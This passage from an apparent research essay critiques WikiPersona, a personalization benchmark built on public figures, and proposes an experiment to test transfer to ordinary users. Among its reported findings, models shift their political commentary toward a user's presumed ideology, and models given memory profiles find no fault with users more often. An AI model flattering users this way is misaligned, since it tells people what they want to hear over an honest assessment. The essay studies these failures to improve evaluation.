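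This is an inference about a model nobody has built, but existing models make a related error. They tend to apply a stored preference where it doesn't belong. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a user's request and one of the user's preferences, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, inform part of the answer or determine all of it. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time and the models only 6–38% of the time, although the prompt included a reminder to consider whether the preference applied.

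Feng and colleagues report that more capable models were worse at this. Their figures don't fully fit that pattern, since GPT-5 scored 12% but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 6%. Newer models may do better. Having the model first work out what the user probably meant fixed nearly 80% of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant.

Training on WikiPersona is unlikely to stop a model from personalizing every answer. Its questions were written so that the public figure would want a different answer than other people would, so a model isn't penalized for always personalizing.

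### Too much or too little trust in what a user says

A model's estimate of a user's view on an issue should also balance the prediction from the user's ideology against any single statement the user makes about that issue. For citizens, stable views that departed from their ideology made up 42% of the variation, and instability made up 45%. The best estimate of a citizen's stable view is therefore about halfway between the prediction and the statement (0.42 / (0.42 + 0.45) = 48% of the way from the prediction to the statement).

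For legislators, nobody knows how the 45% that ideology leaves unexplained divides between exceptions and instability. If exceptions made up 10 points and instability 35, a model trained on legislators would move only 22% of the way toward what the user said, and would give little weight to a conservative's firm support for more immigration. If the split were 30 and 15, the model would move 67% of the way, and would treat a passing remark about unions as a settled opinion. Training on legislators could therefore produce either error, and existing data aren't enough to tell which is more likely.

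Training on data like WikiPersona's probably makes a model rely too heavily on people's choices. GPT-4 picked a winner for every pair, so a model trained on its labels has little chance to learn that some choices mean nothing.

Invented users can have the same defect. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, generated 1,500 users from age, location and gender, and found that the first descriptions were too vague to settle many choices. A user whose description didn't mention diet might prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, they had a language model choose at random and add a detail to the description that would justify the choice next time. The average uncertainty of a label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin toss has 0.69). If all choices were equally uncertain, this would mean picking the same answer about 97% of the time instead of about 66%. This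 is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it removes people who have no preference.

Real people are much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and favored the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% when they had first called one answer only slightly better.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite error, missing a firm but unusual view, more directly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on news items for a user. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). All 13 models shifted toward the politics they associated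 with the user's type when the prompt gave no opinion.

Most models followed the user's opinion when it conflicted with the type, but not all did. When a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8 points to the right and Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9. Kimi's result is harder to interpret because it tended to move away from a user's opinion even with no type in the prompt. The judges agreed less closely in these mixed cases, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

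A benchmark made of senators would rarely detect this failure, because a conservative senator's opinions nearly always match the label. A model that responded only to the label would score almost the same as one that responded to the person's opinions. Yet among the 13 models, those that responded most to the label tended to respond least to the opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

### Scores raised by recall

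Language models can identify many public figures even from anonymized text, but nobody has measured how much this raises scores on WikiPersona.

Any current model can recall Bernie Sanders's politics, but it has to infer an ordinary user's from the conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. Two models then inferred the students' political views from these conversations. According to the students' ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of them and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%.

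The same study found that giving a model more information about users can make it agree with them too readily. When requests for personal advice included the students' memory profiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more likely to find no fault with the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 33% more likely. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. A benchmark that rewards the answer a person would like best can't count this as an error, whether or not it uses public figures.

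### Everyday requests and poorer users

WikiPersona includes no poor people and few requests for which a celebrity would want the same response as everyone else. We can only infer how these gaps affect ordinary users, but two studies of assistants with memory suggest that the effect could be serious.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on memories of that person and the other didn't. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories:

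| Instructions | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

People liked personalized answers less as the personalization became stronger. From each person's 100 questions, the researchers had selected the 15 where memory changed the answer most, so these results don't describe a typical request. Results also varied by model. With the middle instruction, users preferred the version with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but clearly disliked it from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

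Model judges favored answers with memory more often than users did. In the 291 pairs where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a widely used reward model chose it 81% of the time when given the memories. GPT-4 may likewise have overrated WikiPersona's personalized answers when it judged that celebrities would prefer them.

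A benchmark that includes only wealthy people cannot show whether a model interprets poorer users' feelings less accurately. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same emotional scenarios with different user profiles. Several of the stronger models interpreted the scenarios more accurately when the profile described someone socially advantaged. Nobody has tested whether training a model only on wealthy people would widen this gap.

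### How a benchmark could rank methods wrongly

If every method scored ten points lower on ordinary users, developers could still use celebrities to choose the best one. A bigger problem would arise if the methods ranked differently on ordinary users. In WikiPersona, a description inferred by GPT-4 worked better than two raw examples, although the description averaged 209 words and the examples 536. Tang and colleagues conclude that short, precise descriptions are preferable.

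That advantage may come partly from choosing people who are easy to summarize. An issue-by-issue list of past answers might work better for someone who votes conservative, wants more immigration and has never thought about unions.

The shares from the opinion surveys allow a rough comparison between a description that conveys a person's exact ideology and a record that contains their earlier answer on the same issue. For citizens, the description gives the right side of an issue 62% of the time and the record 69%. For legislators, the description is right 77% of the time, and the record would be less accurate only if their retest correlation were below 0.74. At 0.65, the record would be right 73% of the time, and at 0.85, 82%. Elites' opinions seem to be much more stable than the public's, so the description could be more accurate than the record for legislators, but this is far from certain.

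The interview study by Park and colleagues is evidence against this, because bullet-point summaries of ordinary people's interviews were nearly as useful as the full transcripts. However, those summaries recorded what each person had said, so they could include an odd opinion about immigration that a summary like "a moderate conservative" would omit.

Researchers have measured a change of order in a neighboring case. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 questions to detect assistants that overuse what they know about a user. An assistant loses points if it brings up the user's hobbies in an unrelated answer, agrees with a false statement or keeps giving much the same reply. They also tested how well the same systems recalled past conversations. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better in both columns:

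| Memory system | Recall | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 |
| Plain retrieval of past messages | 49 | 56 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 46 |
| MEMOS | 78 | 42 |
| MemU | 57 | 40 |

MEMOS was by far the best at recall and nearly the worst at restraint. The two systems that ranked lowest on restraint summarize the user or build a picture of their persona, while plain retrieval looks up old messages that resemble the question. Mem0 did badly on both tests, so the rankings don't fully reverse. Still, a developer who looked only at recall would have chosen MEMOS over plain retrieval, while users who mostly ask ordinary questions might have preferred plain retrieval.

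The mix of questions alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose method A personalizes every answer and satisfies users 70% of the time when their preferences matter and 40% when they don't. Method B is more cautious and satisfies them 60% and 50% of the time. A wins on any benchmark where preferences matter in more than half the questions. If they matter in only a fifth of real requests, B wins by 52% to 46%.

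The gap between personalization methods also depends on how strongly users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. All but one performed about equally well on real people's ratings of Reddit post summaries, but the gap reached 36% on a synthetic dataset whose users disagreed about everything by design. WikiPersona's divergent questions are closer to the synthetic dataset, so they probably exaggerate how much the choice of method matters.

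### What such a benchmark can still test

Benchmarks based on public figures are still useful. They can show whether a method uses information about a person at all. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving their shared model the wrong person's description. A method that can't tell Sanders's preferences from Trump's is unlikely to work for people whose preferences are harder to infer, so failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it.

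A method can also transfer to real people even if the users it was trained on are unrealistic. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on their invented users and then tested it on 50 real people. Each person chose between a few pairs of answers, then compared a personalized answer with an ordinary one for each of 11 new questions. The personalized answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% for invented users.

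Inconsistent choices alone could account for nearly all of that drop, so it may have little to do with transfer. If people repeat 68% of their choices, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and all lean equally strongly toward one answer, they pick that answer about 80% of the time. A method that identified the answer they lean toward 83% of the time would then correctly predict about 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2, or 70%, of their actual choices. The two figures come from different people and tasks, so the close match to the observed drop is partly luck, but a raw comparison between synthetic and real users can still be misleading.

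The study by Singh and colleagues is the best available precedent for the claim that public figures could work as training data. It covers only harmless subjects such as travel, because the researchers deliberately left out questions about values, where legislators and citizens differ most in how their opinions relate to one another.

The other argument in the benchmark's favor is that a bad starting point may not matter for long, because a model can adapt to its user. That could work for someone who uses an assistant every day and gives feedback on its answers, but with a new or occasional user the model has little more than its starting point. In one of the synthetic datasets that Dong and colleagues used, the best method needed only 30 to 300 of a new user's own preference pairs to come close to a model trained on all of that user's data. Those users never contradicted themselves, however.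 If real users choose against their own preference one time in five, a standard approximation is that a model needs 1 / (1 − 2 × 0.2)², or about 2.8, times as many pairs. That would be roughly 80 to 800, and participants in PRISM had only about five conversations each.

### A test of transfer

The missing experiment is not hard to design. Researchers would train the same method on three groups, with equal numbers of people and preference pairs:

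- public figures, with labels from a language model
- ordinary people, with labels from a language model that has read about their background and views
- ordinary people who label their own pairs

They would then test all three versions on a new sample of ordinary people who choose for themselves. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of using famous people, and comparing the last two would show the effect of using a model's labels. If they tested only the first and third, a poor result could come from either the famous people or the model's labels.

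Participants should answer the same items twice, some weeks apart, and should be allowed to answer "no preference". Comparing the two rounds shows how consistent each person is, so that researchers don't mistake noise for failed transfer. The items should include policy questions, everyday requests and some requests where personalization would be out of place. The sample needs enough people on low incomes for researchers to report that group's results separately.

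A simple summary is the share of the possible improvement that carries over:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{A_{\text{public figures}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the test sample after training on public figures, after training on ordinary people, and with no personalization. If these were 57%, 65% and 55%, transfer would be 0.2. A negative value would mean that training on public figures gave lower accuracy than no personalization. Researchers should also report each model's confidence, since a model can give ideology too much weight and still pick the right side as often as before. If they compare how strongly predicted opinions correlate, they should compare models at equal reliability, as Bang and colleagues did, because random answers weaken the correlations for any model.

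The test would need more people than Singh and colleagues had. If two versions disagree on a quarter of the choices, detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes at least 2,200 judgments, and more if judgments from the same person tend to be alike. Fifty people answering 11 questions each provide only 550. About 500 people answering 20 questions each would be enough to compare groups as well.

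Results broken down by political engagement and issue would be more informative than the average. If the calculation with legislators' weights is right, transfer from politicians should be fairly good among people who follow politics closely, and close to zero or negative among those who don't. It should also be better for Medicare and taxes than for immigration and marijuana, where people's views are firm but hard to predict from their other opinions.

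Supporters of benchmarks based on public figures would have a strong case if transfer were close to 1 even among the least engaged users, and if the methods ranked the same with both kinds of training data. If transfer were 0.5 and the ranking stayed the same, data from public figures would still be good enough for choosing a method, but not for training the final model. The critics would be right if transfer were low among less engaged users, or if raw records outperformed short descriptions only when tested on ordinary people. If even training on ordinary people barely beat no personalization, the method itself would have failed, and we would learn little about public figures from the test.

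A limited version of this test could use existing data. Broockman asked state legislators many of the same policy questions he asked citizens, and 513 of those citizens answered twice. Researchers could fit a model to the legislators' answers, use it to predict each citizen's view on one issue from their views on the others, and compare its predictions with those of a model fitted to other citizens. This would cover opinions on policy rather than on AI answers, and legislators rather than actors or athletes. But it would replace the calculation with a measurement for legislators, the public figures whose opinions on different issues are most closely linked.
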